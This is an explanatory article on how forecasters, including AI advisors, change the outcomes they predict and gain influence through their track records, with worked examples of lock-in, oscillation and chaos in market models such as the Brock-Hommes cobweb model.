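# AI advisors whose influence depends on their track record, and how this can destabilize what they predict

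## What does it mean for a forecast to change its outcome, and for accuracy to earn influence?

A forecast can change the outcome it describes because people act on it. Suppose several AI systems each publish a forecast of next month's price for the same asset. Investors trade on the forecasts, and their orders push the price up or down. When the month ends, the investors compare each forecast with the actual price, and some switch to the system that came closest. More investors then trade on that system's next forecast, so it has a larger effect on the next price.

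An advisor is a person, rule or AI system whose forecasts others act on. Its influence is the weight of its forecast in the actions that determine the outcome, and the weights of all advisors sum to one. Its track record is the series of past forecast errors, or past profits, by which people judge it. In the example, forecasts and influence form a loop, because forecasts affect the outcome and influence shifts once people compare the outcome with the forecasts. Depending on the market and on how readily people change advisors, the loop may settle down, end with one advisor holding almost all influence, oscillate or become chaotic. Chaos here means irregular motion that a fixed rule produces without outside randomness, and in which tiny initial differences grow.

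### How forecasts move outcomes

When people react to a prediction, their reaction may change the result. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists election polls, epidemiological forecasts, credit scores, traffic estimates, chatbots and AI assistants as examples. Feedback is positive when a higher forecast raises the outcome, as when traders who expect an asset to gain value buy it and raise its price. Feedback is negative when a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road.

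Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, ran laboratory markets of both kinds. Their two price rules, as Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets"*, writes them, are

- positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast)
- negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

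with a small random shock added each period. The positive rule describes an asset with an expected dividend of 3 per period and an interest rate of 5% (20/21 is 1/1.05). Its fundamental price, the discounted value of all expected dividends, is 3/0.05 = 60. The negative rule suits a farm product: growers who expect a high price produce more, and the extra supply brings the price down. An average forecast of 60 produces a price of 60 under both rules. An average forecast of 70 produces about 69.5 with positive feedback and about 50.5 with negative feedback.

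### How accuracy earns influence

The other link needs a rule that turns track records into shares of influence. Kopányi, Rabanal and colleagues (2018), in *Can successful forecasters help stabilize asset prices in a learning to forecast experiment?*, use the standard one. Their participants play advisors to investors, and the investors tend to follow whoever has been most accurate lately, much as money managers with good results gain clients. If eₕ is advisor h's average squared forecast error over a recent window (three periods in their experiment), that advisor's share is

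shareₕ = exp(−β × eₕ) / Σᵢ exp(−β × eᵢ)

where the sum runs over all advisors. The market's average forecast is then each advisor's forecast times its share, added up.

The parameter β, the intensity of choice, sets how strongly influence shifts towards advisors with better track records. At β = 0, accuracy makes no difference and every advisor has an equal share. As β grows without limit, all influence goes to the most accurate advisor, or is split equally among those tied for best. If three advisors, A, B and C, have recently missed the price by 1, 2 and 3 units every period, their average squared errors are 1, 4 and 9.

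| β | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 45.7% | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | over 99.999% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |

(Kopányi and colleagues chose 0.1 and 5 as their mild and strong settings.)

The ratio of advisor A's share to advisor B's is exp(β × (e_B − e_A)), so only the difference between their average squared errors matters. If every advisor's average squared error rises by the same amount, nobody loses influence, however bad the forecasts have become. Because errors are squared, the same one-unit edge in accuracy shifts far more influence in turbulent times, when everyone is forecasting badly. Missing by 2 instead of 1 adds 3 to the squared error, while missing by 11 instead of 10 adds 21.

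The size of β can only be interpreted relative to the units of the errors. Recording prices in cents instead of dollars multiplies every squared error by 10,000, so a β of 0.0005 in cents gives the same behaviour as a β of 5 in dollars. The size of β also depends on units in models that judge advisors by profit, where profit replaces the negative squared error in the formula.

*Heterogeneous Agent Models in Economics and Finance* (Hommes, 2005) interprets a high β as a sign that people observe performance accurately, rather than that they are impatient. In the economic models that use this rule, people observe performance with some noise, and β is inversely related to the variance of that noise. An infinite β describes people who see exactly which forecasting rule did best and all adopt it. So a loop that becomes unstable at high β does so when people are better at identifying which rule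 recently did best.

### Steady states, and how they lose stability

Whether such a loop settles down depends on what happens when the same update is repeated, and the simplest version has one changing quantity. Let x be the price's distance from its fundamental value this month, and let x' = f(x) be the distance next month. A steady state is a value x\* for which f(x\*) = x\*, so the distance stays the same from one month to the next. The University of Manchester lecture notes *Maps and their bifurcation* show that, on a graph of next month's value against this month's, steady states lie where the curve f crosses the diagonal line x' = x.

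A steady state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Close to x\* the curve is nearly a straight line, so if x differs from x\* by a small amount d this month, next month's difference is about s × d, where s is the slope of f at x\*. A month later it is about s² × d, then s³ × d. The disturbance dies out if s is between −1 and 1 and grows if s is outside that range. x stays on the same side of the steady state if s is positive and switches sides each month if s is negative. If s is exactly 1 or −1, the straight-line approximation can't show whether the steady state is stable. The test covers only small disturbances, and a large one may move the system to a different steady state.

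If everyone in the two laboratory markets forecast last period's price, the slopes would be 20/21 and −20/21, both just inside the stable range. Without shocks, a gap from 60 would shrink by about 5% a period and halve in roughly 14 periods. With real participants, Heemeijer and colleagues found that prices converged quickly under negative feedback, whereas the experiments that Kopányi and colleagues review show that positive feedback can carry prices away from the fundamental value in bubbles and crashes. Stability therefore depends on how people forecast as well as on the price rule, and changing who has influence changes the market's overall way of forecasting.

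A bifurcation occurs when a parameter such as β crosses a threshold and the long-run behaviour changes in kind. Three types matter for feedback loops between forecasts and influence.

In a pitchfork bifurcation, the slope at the steady state rises past 1. The old steady state becomes unstable, and two new stable ones appear on either side of it, as *Bifurcations in One-Dimensional Discrete Systems* illustrates. The map x' = (1 + m)x − x³ is a simple case. Its slope at x = 0 is 1 + m, so when m is slightly negative, the system returns to 0. When m is 0.04, the system moves away from 0 and settles at 0.2 or −0.2, depending on which side it started. A market that went through a pitchfork would settle at a price that stayed above or below its fundamental price, depending on an early chance event.

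In a period-doubling bifurcation, the slope at the steady state falls below −1. Each correction then overshoots the steady state by more than the original error, and the system ends up alternating between two values. A standard example is the logistic map x' = r × x × (1 − x), which has a steady state at 1 − 1/r with slope 2 − r. That slope reaches −1 at r = 3. At r = 3.2 the steady state still exists, at about 0.69, but the system alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. Raising r further produces cycles of four steps, then eight, and eventually chaos.

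A Hopf bifurcation requires at least two changing quantities, such as the price gap and one advisor's share of influence. Each affects the other with a delay, because the price gap changes the track records, influence then adjusts, and the new influence later moves the price. Plotted against each other, the two quantities spiral in to the steady state before the bifurcation and away from it afterwards. Other forces in the system then stop the outward growth, and in the standard case the quantities keep moving around a closed loop. Hommes describes period doubling in a model of a goods market and Hopf bifurcations in models of an asset market, both occurring as β rises.

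### Can a public forecast be right once people react to it?

Social scientists argued about whether forecasts change their outcomes long before anyone modelled how accuracy earns influence. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome. If the forecaster revises the forecast to allow for this reaction, people react to the revision too, and the corrections never end. Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes, who must decide whether to ride the train to Dover or get off early when Moriarty can anticipate every step of his reasoning.

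In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) imagines a solvent bank in 1932 that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour of insolvency and withdraw their money. He observes that predictions about people become part of the situation they describe, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. A footnote names the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people heard it. Merton also notes that self-fulfilment can help a forecaster's reputation, since whoever predicted the bank's collapse can cite it as proof of having been right all along.

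Two 1954 papers answered Morgenstern by showing that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may lead voters to rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. To see why for a single quantity, let x be the published forecast of the share of drivers who will use a certain bridge, and let R(x) be the share who actually use it after hearing the forecast. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome, the difference must equal zero for some x, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

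This proof doesn't show whether a forecaster would reach the self-consistent forecast. Suppose that all drivers use the bridge when the forecast is below 25%, none do when it is above 75%, and in between the share who do is R(x) = 1.5 − 2x. The self-consistent forecast is 50%, but the slope there is −2, so it fails the stability test. If the forecaster publishes 51% and then each day publishes the previous day's outcome, traffic is 48%, 54%, 42%, 66% and 18%, and after that the bridge alternates between full and empty. With the milder reaction R(x) = 0.75 − 0.5x, the self-consistent forecast is again 50%, but from the same first forecast traffic is 49.5%, then 50.25%, and converges to 50%.

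In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck confused the two issues, taking the theorem to require that a sequence of adjusted forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. They were right, because someone who knows R can solve for 50% and publish it immediately, however steep the curve. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that to know R, the forecaster would need every equation of the model, including how much people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct number even though it exists. Palacio-Vera also cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of the theorem to a farm market in which growers decide output a period ahead. The price approaches equilibrium in shrinking swings when local stability conditions hold and the public forecast is perfect, but never reaches it when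 the forecast is less than perfect.

More than one forecast may also be self-consistent. In Merton's bank, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" can both come true if depositors believe them. If the reaction curve is continuous and both outcomes are stable, the curve must also cross the diagonal between them, at an unstable tipping point. The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast but gives no way to choose among several. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where no correct private forecast was possible.

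*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem is misplaced and that what the proof really has to establish is not mathematical. The assumption that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast does matter. If every driver takes the bridge when the forecast is 50% or lower and none does when it is higher, no single published number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

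Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the continuity problem by letting the forecaster randomize and requiring only that forecasts match outcomes on average, including within specified groups of cases. On the all-or-nothing bridge, a forecaster who publishes a number just above or just below 50%, with equal probability, is right on average but badly wrong every day. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing the reaction curve in advance, but also that these forecasts can be poor, matching outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

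In the 1954 setting, a single forecaster faces a public whose degree of belief is fixed. Palacio-Vera points out that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Once influence depends on accuracy, the degree of belief changes, and the correct forecast changes with it. In the earlier example, the asset has a fundamental price of 60. If advisor B always forecasts 80 and advisor A has half the influence, A's self-consistent forecast is about 78.2, which means that publishing it leads to a price of about 78.2, ignoring the random shock. B misses by 1.8, so influence shifts towards A. By the time A has nine-tenths of the influence, A's self-consistent forecast has dropped to about 73.3, and forecasting 78.2 again would be an error.

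## How does influence change an advisor's apparent accuracy?

When forecasts and influence affect each other, an advisor's errors depend partly on how many people act on its forecast. In an invented example, advisor 1 forecasts 1 and advisor 2 forecasts 0 in every period, and neither knows anything about the outcome.

### Two advisors who never change their forecasts

Let w be advisor 1's influence, so advisor 2 has 1 − w. The average forecast, weighted by influence, is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w. The outcome is

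y = 1/2 + κ(w − 1/2)

where κ (kappa) is the strength and sign of the feedback. At κ = 1 the outcome equals the average forecast. At κ = −1 it lies as far below 1/2 as the average forecast lies above it. At κ = 0 it is always 1/2, and both advisors miss by 1/2.

Advisor 1's squared error is (1 − y)² and advisor 2's is y². Advisor 2's minus advisor 1's is

y² − (1 − y)² = 2y − 1 = κ(2w − 1)

With positive feedback, the advisor with more influence is therefore always the more accurate one. With negative feedback, the advisor with less influence is.

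Suppose people now reassign influence by the exponential rule, looking only at the latest errors. Advisor 1's next share is 1/(1 + exp(−β(2y − 1))). If m = 2w − 1 is advisor 1's lead in influence, which runs from −1 to 1, the rule becomes

m' = tanh(βκm/2)

The function tanh is S-shaped. tanh(x) is close to x for small x and levels off at −1 and 1. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) uses the same form for a goods market with two forecasting rules, but uses profits instead of squared errors.

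Equal influence, m = 0, is always a steady state. The slope there is βκ/2, so this state is stable when β|κ| is below 2 and unstable when it is above 2. At exactly 2, a disturbance still dies out, but ever more slowly. The table shows advisor 1's influence in four runs. The advisors start with almost equal influence in the two runs at β = 4, and one advisor starts with a large lead in the two at β = 1.

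| Period | β = 4, κ = 1 | β = 4, κ = −1 | β = 1, κ = 1 | β = 1, κ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| 7 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Long run | 97.9% | 97.9% and 2.1% in turn | 50% | 50% |

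At β = 4 and κ = 1, if advisor 1 starts with 51% of the influence, its share grows to 97.9%. The outcome is then 0.979 in every period, so advisor 1 misses by only about 0.02 and looks almost perfectly accurate. If advisor 1 had started at 49%, its share would have fallen to 2.1%, and advisor 2 would have the near-perfect record. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which the starting shares determine which advisor becomes dominant.

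At β = 4 and κ = −1, the advisor with most of the influence is wrong. When advisor 1, who forecasts 1, has 97.9% of the influence, the outcome is 0.021. Advisor 2 was nearly right, so almost everyone switches to advisor 2, and the outcome jumps to 0.979. This two-step cycle arises through period doubling, but no further doublings follow. Because tanh is increasing, the map is decreasing when κ is negative, and applying it twice gives an increasing map. Influence measured every second period therefore moves in one direction until it settles, so the system can have a two-step cycle but not chaos.

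Other updating rules can produce chaos. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) analyses drivers who choose between two congestible roads, a case of negative feedback. Their rule multiplies each road's current share of traffic by a factor that falls as the road's latest travel time rises, so the current share affects the next one both directly and through congestion. If the balanced split is 50–50, growing traffic leads to at most a two-step cycle. With any other balanced split, chaos sets in once there is enough traffic.

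Only the product βκ enters the tanh map, so weak feedback with fast switching moves influence along the same path as strong feedback with slow switching if the product is the same, but the advisors' errors differ. At κ = 0.05 and β = 80, the product is again 4 and the winner again ends with 97.9% of the influence, but the outcome is only 0.524 if advisor 1 wins. Advisor 1 then misses by 0.476 and advisor 2 by 0.524, so an advisor can lock in with a record barely better than its rival's.

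The distance between the forecasts matters too. If they are D apart and equally far on either side of the middle, the threshold becomes β|κ|D² = 2, so advisors who nearly agree can't set off the instability. In the laboratory asset market described earlier, κ is 20/21 and the middle is 60. Two fixed forecasts would pass the threshold there if they were more than about 4.6 apart at β = 0.1, or more than 0.65 apart at β = 5.

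### Foresight and self-produced accuracy

Neither advisor in the example has any foresight, because the outcome without feedback is 1/2, equally far from both forecasts. Suppose instead that it is a, so that y = a + κ(w − 1/2). The difference in squared errors is then

(2a − 1) + κ(2w − 1)

The first term measures foresight, meaning whose forecast was closer to what would have happened anyway. The second measures self-produced accuracy, which an advisor gains because people follow its advice. People who see only the track record see the sum of the two terms and can't separate them.

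The second term can outweigh the first. Let a = 0.6, so that advisor 1 has the better forecast, and keep β = 4 and κ = 1. If advisor 2 starts with 75% of the influence, it ends with about 94%. The outcome settles near 0.16, so advisor 2 misses by 0.16 and advisor 1 by 0.84, and advisor 2 continues to appear more accurate despite having less foresight.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a deployed model in a similar way. One part is its error on the data before deployment, and the other is the change in error that results when deployment shifts the data. They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second "steering", although steering need not be deliberate. We can likewise subtract an advisor's error at one level of influence from its error at another. With a = 1/2, advisor 1's squared error is 0.25 at equal influence and 0.0005 after lock-in, so influence accounts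 for the whole improvement. With κ = −1, the error rises to 0.958 when advisor 1 has 97.9% of the influence, and the extra 0.708 is not evidence of poor foresight.

In medicine, predictions that make themselves accurate can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model of six-month survival to ration palliative radiotherapy. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so without it these patients die even sooner.

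In an invented example, a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients, and 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The hospital then stops treating the second group, and survival in that group drops to 20%. A common measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital withdrew a treatment that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases form a substantial class under simple assumptions, including a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment is useless for the decision, because using it changed no outcomes.

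A useful warning can look like a mistake for the same reason. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, give the example of a shop whose forecasting system predicts that a product will run out. The shop reorders early, sales stay flat, and the record looks as it would if demand had never been a problem. If managers give more influence to the system with the fewest apparent false alarms, they may drop the one whose warnings they acted on.

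Comparing advisors on the same outcomes also ignores how those outcomes would have changed if people had followed a different advisor. After lock-in on advisor 1, advisor 2 misses by 0.98. But if everyone had followed advisor 2, the outcome would have been 0 and advisor 2 would have been exactly right. Computer scientists who study repeated decisions have met this problem too. They usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the gap between its losses and those of the best alternative on the same sequence of events. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) points out that regret loses much of its meaning when events react to the algorithm's choices, and describes an algorithm with low regret that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

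The paper proposes policy regret instead, which compares the algorithm's results with what would have happened if the alternative had been used and the world had reacted to it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses this standard for opponents that adapt. The standard is much harder to meet. If the world's reaction can depend on the entire past, no algorithm that sees only the results of its own choices can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero. If the reaction depends only on a limited number of recent choices, a guarantee is possible because the algorithm can stay with one choice long enough to see its effect. Similarly, people may have to follow advisor 2 for a while to learn how well its advice works.

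### What if the advisors learn?

The example has no noise and assumes that people remember only one period. With noise, lock-in need not be permanent. At β = 4 and κ = 1, a single shock of slightly more than 0.48 against the leading advisor reverses the ranking and can shift influence to the rival, while small shocks leave the leader in place. A longer memory doesn't remove lock-in, because errors are constant during lock-in and their average equals the latest error. Slower updating can dampen the alternation under negative feedback, and a cap on influence would limit how far any lead can grow.

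The more serious objection is that real advisors don't repeat a failed forecast forever, and it defeats the alternating case. Suppose advisor 2 notices the swings and starts to forecast 1/2, while advisor 1 still forecasts 1. With κ = −1 the outcome is now 1/2 − w/2, which is always closer to advisor 2's forecast. At β = 4 advisor 2's influence settles at about 80%, and the outcome stays near 0.40. One advisor who learns is enough to end the cycle, so it is not true in general that whoever is followed must be wrong.

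Under positive feedback, learning instead removes the difference in track records, but leaves accuracy just as self-produced as before. In the lock-in on advisor 1, the outcome is 0.979. If advisor 2 then begins to forecast the previous outcome, its small remaining share of influence no longer pulls the outcome towards 0, so the outcome rises to 1. Advisor 2's forecasts follow, and soon both advisors are exactly right. Influence returns to equal shares. But the outcome stays at 1 only because both advisors forecast it, and if the lock-in had been on advisor 2, the outcome would have stayed at 0. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such self-confirming states to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

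The tests of average accuracy that Perdomo studied would not reveal accuracy produced by an advisor's own influence either. An advisor may also be able to learn less as its influence grows. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, behave in ways that make the predictions true, while the wider population behaves in ways that make them false. An advisor that learns only from its followers could then become more confident and less accurate about everyone else.

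AI forecasters learn differently depending on the model. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) placed language models in simulated laboratory markets and found that under positive feedback they reasoned as trend followers, expecting a rising price to keep rising. In similar experiments, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that several stronger models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast the fundamental price, while models such as Qwen3-14B extrapolated aggressively enough to create large bubbles. Models that forecast the fundamental price would pull a market away from an arbitrary lock-in, while models that extrapolate could make the price less stable than two fixed forecasts do. The threshold of 2 and the two-step cycle are therefore specific to advisors who never change their forecasts. But a track record mixes foresight with influence even when advisors learn,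 because the mixing results from the feedback itself.

### What historical data cannot show

People often judge a new forecaster on historical data, from a time when nobody acted on its forecasts. This avoids self-produced accuracy but leaves open how the forecaster will perform once people follow it. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that such data can't answer the question, using a model with a single step:

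Y = μ(H) + κA + ε

H is what the forecaster knows, Y is the next outcome, and μ(H) is the part of Y that H determines. A is the action that the forecast triggers, such as a purchase, and ε is noise with variance σ². (Schmitt calls the feedback coefficient β, but κ avoids confusion with the intensity of choice.)

In the historical data nobody acted on the forecast, so A = 0 and the term with κ disappears. The data have exactly the same distribution whether κ is 1, 0 or −1, and collecting more of them doesn't help. After deployment, the forecast f(H) leads to an action π(H), and the expected squared error is

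E[(f(H) − μ(H) − κπ(H))²] + σ²

This is a quadratic function of κ, so the error after deployment depends on a number about which the historical data contain no information.

For example, suppose H has mean 0 and variance 1, μ(H) = H, and σ² = 0.25. A bold forecaster publishes H, the best possible forecast on the historical data, and a cautious one publishes H/2. In each case, people take an action equal to the forecast.

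| κ | Bold forecaster's expected squared error | Cautious forecaster's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as in the historical data) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster is more accurate than the cautious one on the historical data, but becomes less accurate after deployment if feedback is negative enough. Schmitt proves a general version of this reversal. If the cautious forecaster publishes a fraction c of the bold forecast, it becomes the more accurate of the two once the strength of the negative feedback, multiplied by the degree of adoption, exceeds (1 − c)/(1 + c), which is one third when c = 1/2.

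Strictly, the theorem covers only histories in which nobody acted on the forecasts, but a history in which influence never varied has a similar defect. For example, after the lock-in on advisor 1, influence and outcome are both 0.979 in every period. This fits a = 1/2 and κ = 1, where advisor 1 has no foresight, but it fits a = 0.979 and κ = 0 equally well, where advisor 1's forecast would have been nearly right regardless of who followed it. In the first periods of that run, influence and outcome rise together, which would reveal κ if a were known to be constant. In a real market, the underlying conditions also change, and influence moves towards whoever has just forecast them well, so the effect of influence is hard to separate from the effect of those conditions.

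The sociologist Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests for self-fulfilment by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If advisor 1 had forecast 0.3 with 97.9% of the influence, the outcome would have been about 0.29, so advisor 1 would again have looked very accurate. Biggs notes that people inside such a process tend to misread it, because beliefs often do reflect reality, and that experiments provide the strongest proof of self-fulfilment. In one well-known design, researchers choose pupils at random, tell their teacher that these pupils have unusual potential, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. Since the choice was random, any systematic difference comes from the teacher's expectations.

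Schmitt's third theorem applies the same idea to forecasts. If some of the actions vary at random, for example because a trading firm randomizes the size or timing of small orders, an analyst can use ordinary regression to estimate κ and then the error after deployment. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the bound on the error in the estimate of κ. The analyst also needs to know which forecast led to which action, but Xie and colleagues observe that organizations often keep forecasts, decisions and logs in separate systems.

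Such an experiment isn't always necessary. Schmitt also shows that the gap between historical and deployed error is small when the actions are small or barely move the outcome, so even a complicated model may need no correction if it trades little money, and a simple model may need a large one if it controls a lot. The regression result assumes linear feedback over a short horizon, but in real markets an order's price impact grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an estimate of κ from small random orders would overstate the effect of large ones.

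## Why can switching to the better forecaster destabilize a goods market?

In the two-advisor example, negative feedback made influence swing back and forth, and one advisor who learned was enough to end the swings. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) shows that a good forecaster may not stabilize a market if the good forecast costs money. In its model, producers choose between two forecasts, one of which is always exactly right, and move towards whichever has earned more. The price can still fluctuate chaotically.

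### A market with a perfect forecast for sale

In the model, a good such as pigs or corn cannot be stored and takes one period to produce, so producers choose their output before they know the price. Economists call this a cobweb model, after the pattern prices and quantities trace on a supply and demand diagram.

At price p, consumers buy a − dp. A producer who expects a price f produces s × f, which is the most profitable output if producing q units costs q²/(2s). There are two ways to form the expectation. The free forecast is last period's price. The other forecast is perfect and costs C per period. Let n be the share of producers who buy the perfect forecast, which is its influence. The market clears when

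a − dpₜ = n × s × pₜ + (1 − n) × s × pₜ₋₁

The steady-state price is a/(d + s), where demand meets supply. If xₜ is the price's distance from it, the market-clearing condition becomes

xₜ = −[(1 − n)s / (d + ns)] × xₜ₋₁

If everyone uses the free forecast, each gap is −s/d times the previous one. If everyone buys the perfect forecast, the gap disappears within one period.

A producer who expected f and receives p earns

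p × sf − (sf)²/(2s) = (s/2)p² − (s/2)(p − f)²

The first term is the same for everyone, so before the cost of forecasting, profits differ only because of squared forecast errors. The perfect forecast has no error, and the free forecast misses by the change in price. The perfect forecast therefore earns (s/2)(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)² more, before its cost. Producers compare these profits after each period, and the share who buy the perfect forecast for the next one is

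n = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(s/2)(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)² − C]))

This is the exponential rule from earlier, applied to profit after forecasting costs.

### How calm leads to the next swing

Hommes simulates the model with d = 0.5, s = 1.35 and C = 1. (The value of a only sets the general price level.) With these values, the perfect forecast pays for itself when the price has changed by more than √(2C/s), or about 1.22. The table shows the market at β = 5, starting from a price 0.1 above the steady state, when few producers are buying the perfect forecast.

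| Period | Distance from steady-state price | Size of price change | Share buying the perfect forecast for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.36 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 12.3% |
| 3 | −1.22 | 1.90 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| 5 | −0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.7% |

At first the price hardly moves. Both forecasts are nearly right, so almost nobody pays for the perfect one. But producers who use the free forecast respond to a slightly high price by producing too much. The price falls below the steady state, they then produce too little, and each swing is larger than the last. By period 3 the free forecast has missed by 1.90, and its users have lost far more than the perfect forecast would have cost. Nearly everyone then buys the perfect forecast, and the price returns almost exactly to the steady state. Once the price stops swinging, the perfect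 forecast is again not worth buying, and by period 5 almost everyone has dropped it.

The second burst peaks in period 13, at 0.84 below the steady state. The price change that period, 1.17, is slightly too small to make the perfect forecast worthwhile, so only 40% of producers buy it and the correction takes longer than in the first burst. The timing of each burst depends on small differences in how the previous one ended. The second burst leaves a gap of about 0.04, much larger than the gap after the first, so the third needs less time to build up and peaks in period 19.

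Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who forecast badly lose money and disappear from the market. Hommes points out that the perfect forecasters in this market can't drive out the others, because the free forecast does nearly as well most of the time. John Conlisk had shown in 1980 that people who imitate can survive alongside people who pay to optimize, but in his model nobody's choices affected the state of the economy. Costs alone explain why the cheap method survives, but the swings also require forecasts to affect prices.

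### The threshold

The model has two changing quantities, the price and the share n, but near the steady state we can treat n as constant. A small gap changes the profit difference only by its square, which is much smaller still. With no price changes, the perfect forecast's net advantage is −C, so the share who buy it is

n\* = 1 / (1 + exp(βC))

The slope for the price gap is −(1 − n\*)s / (d + n\*s). It reaches −1 when (1 − n\*)s = d + n\*s, which means n\* = (1 − d/s)/2. Setting the two expressions for n\* equal gives

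β = (1/C) × ln((s + d)/(s − d)) = (2/C) × artanh(d/s)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With Hommes's numbers, the steady state needs at least 31.5% of producers to buy the perfect forecast, and the threshold is β = 0.78. This matches the period doubling that Hommes reports at about 0.77. At β = 0, half of the producers buy the perfect forecast regardless of profit and the slope is only −0.57. At β = 5 it is −2.63, so a small gap grows more than two and a half times each period.

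Just above the threshold, the price alternates between two values. At β = 2, it is 0.48 above the steady state in one period and 0.48 below it in the next. The free forecast is then wrong by 0.95 every time, but the perfect forecast costs 1 and would add only 0.61 to profit, so most producers don't buy it and the swings persist. The share who do buy it stays at 31.5%, which is just enough to stop the swings from growing. Applying the stability test to this cycle shows that it also becomes unstable, at a β of about 2.37.

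### Chaos at high β, and calm at infinite β

As β rises further, the motion becomes more complicated. At β = 5, Hommes's simulation shows irregular movement that never settles into a cycle, and almost all starting points lead to the same pattern. For large β, tiny initial differences grow on average, so the motion is chaotic. Hommes calls this progression to chaos a "rational route to randomness" because a higher β means producers are better at choosing the more profitable forecast.

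Hommes and Brock also proved that if s/d is above 1 and C is positive, the model has strange attractors for a set of β values with positive Lebesgue measure. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches over time, and a strange attractor has an intricate shape on which the motion is chaotic. Positive Lebesgue measure means that the chaotic values of β have a total length greater than zero, so they are more than a few isolated points. The theorem doesn't establish chaos at every high β, and the price may follow a regular cycle at some values in between. It also doesn't show that β = 5 is one of the chaotic values, and the evidence for chaos there comes from the simulation.

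The proof relies on paths that come close to being homoclinic. A homoclinic path starts arbitrarily near the steady state, moves away from it and eventually returns. Henri Poincaré found around 1890, while studying how three bodies move under gravity, that such paths make a system's behaviour very complicated. In the cobweb model, such a path means that cheap forecasts push the price away when it is near the steady state, and the rush to buy the perfect forecast brings it back when it is far away.

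If β is infinite and there is no noise, the price eventually stops moving. All producers use whichever forecast was more profitable in the last period. The price swings further from its steady state until the perfect forecast is worth its cost. Everyone then buys it, and the next price is exactly the steady-state price. Everyone soon returns to the free forecast, which is now exactly right, so the price stays there. Hommes and Brock proved that every path ends this way, even though the steady state is unstable.

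This calm lasts only until something disturbs it. If a change in demand moves the price 0.01 away from the steady state, the gap grows by a factor of 2.7 each period, because everyone is using the free forecast. Five periods later, the free forecast misses by almost 2, so everyone buys the perfect forecast and the price returns close to the steady state. With a small shock in every period, it never stays there. With a high but finite β, the bursts recur even without shocks, because a few producers always use the less profitable forecast. In the table, 0.07% of producers still used the free forecast after period 3, which kept the price 0.001 away from the steady state, and the next burst grew from that gap.

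### What the instability requires

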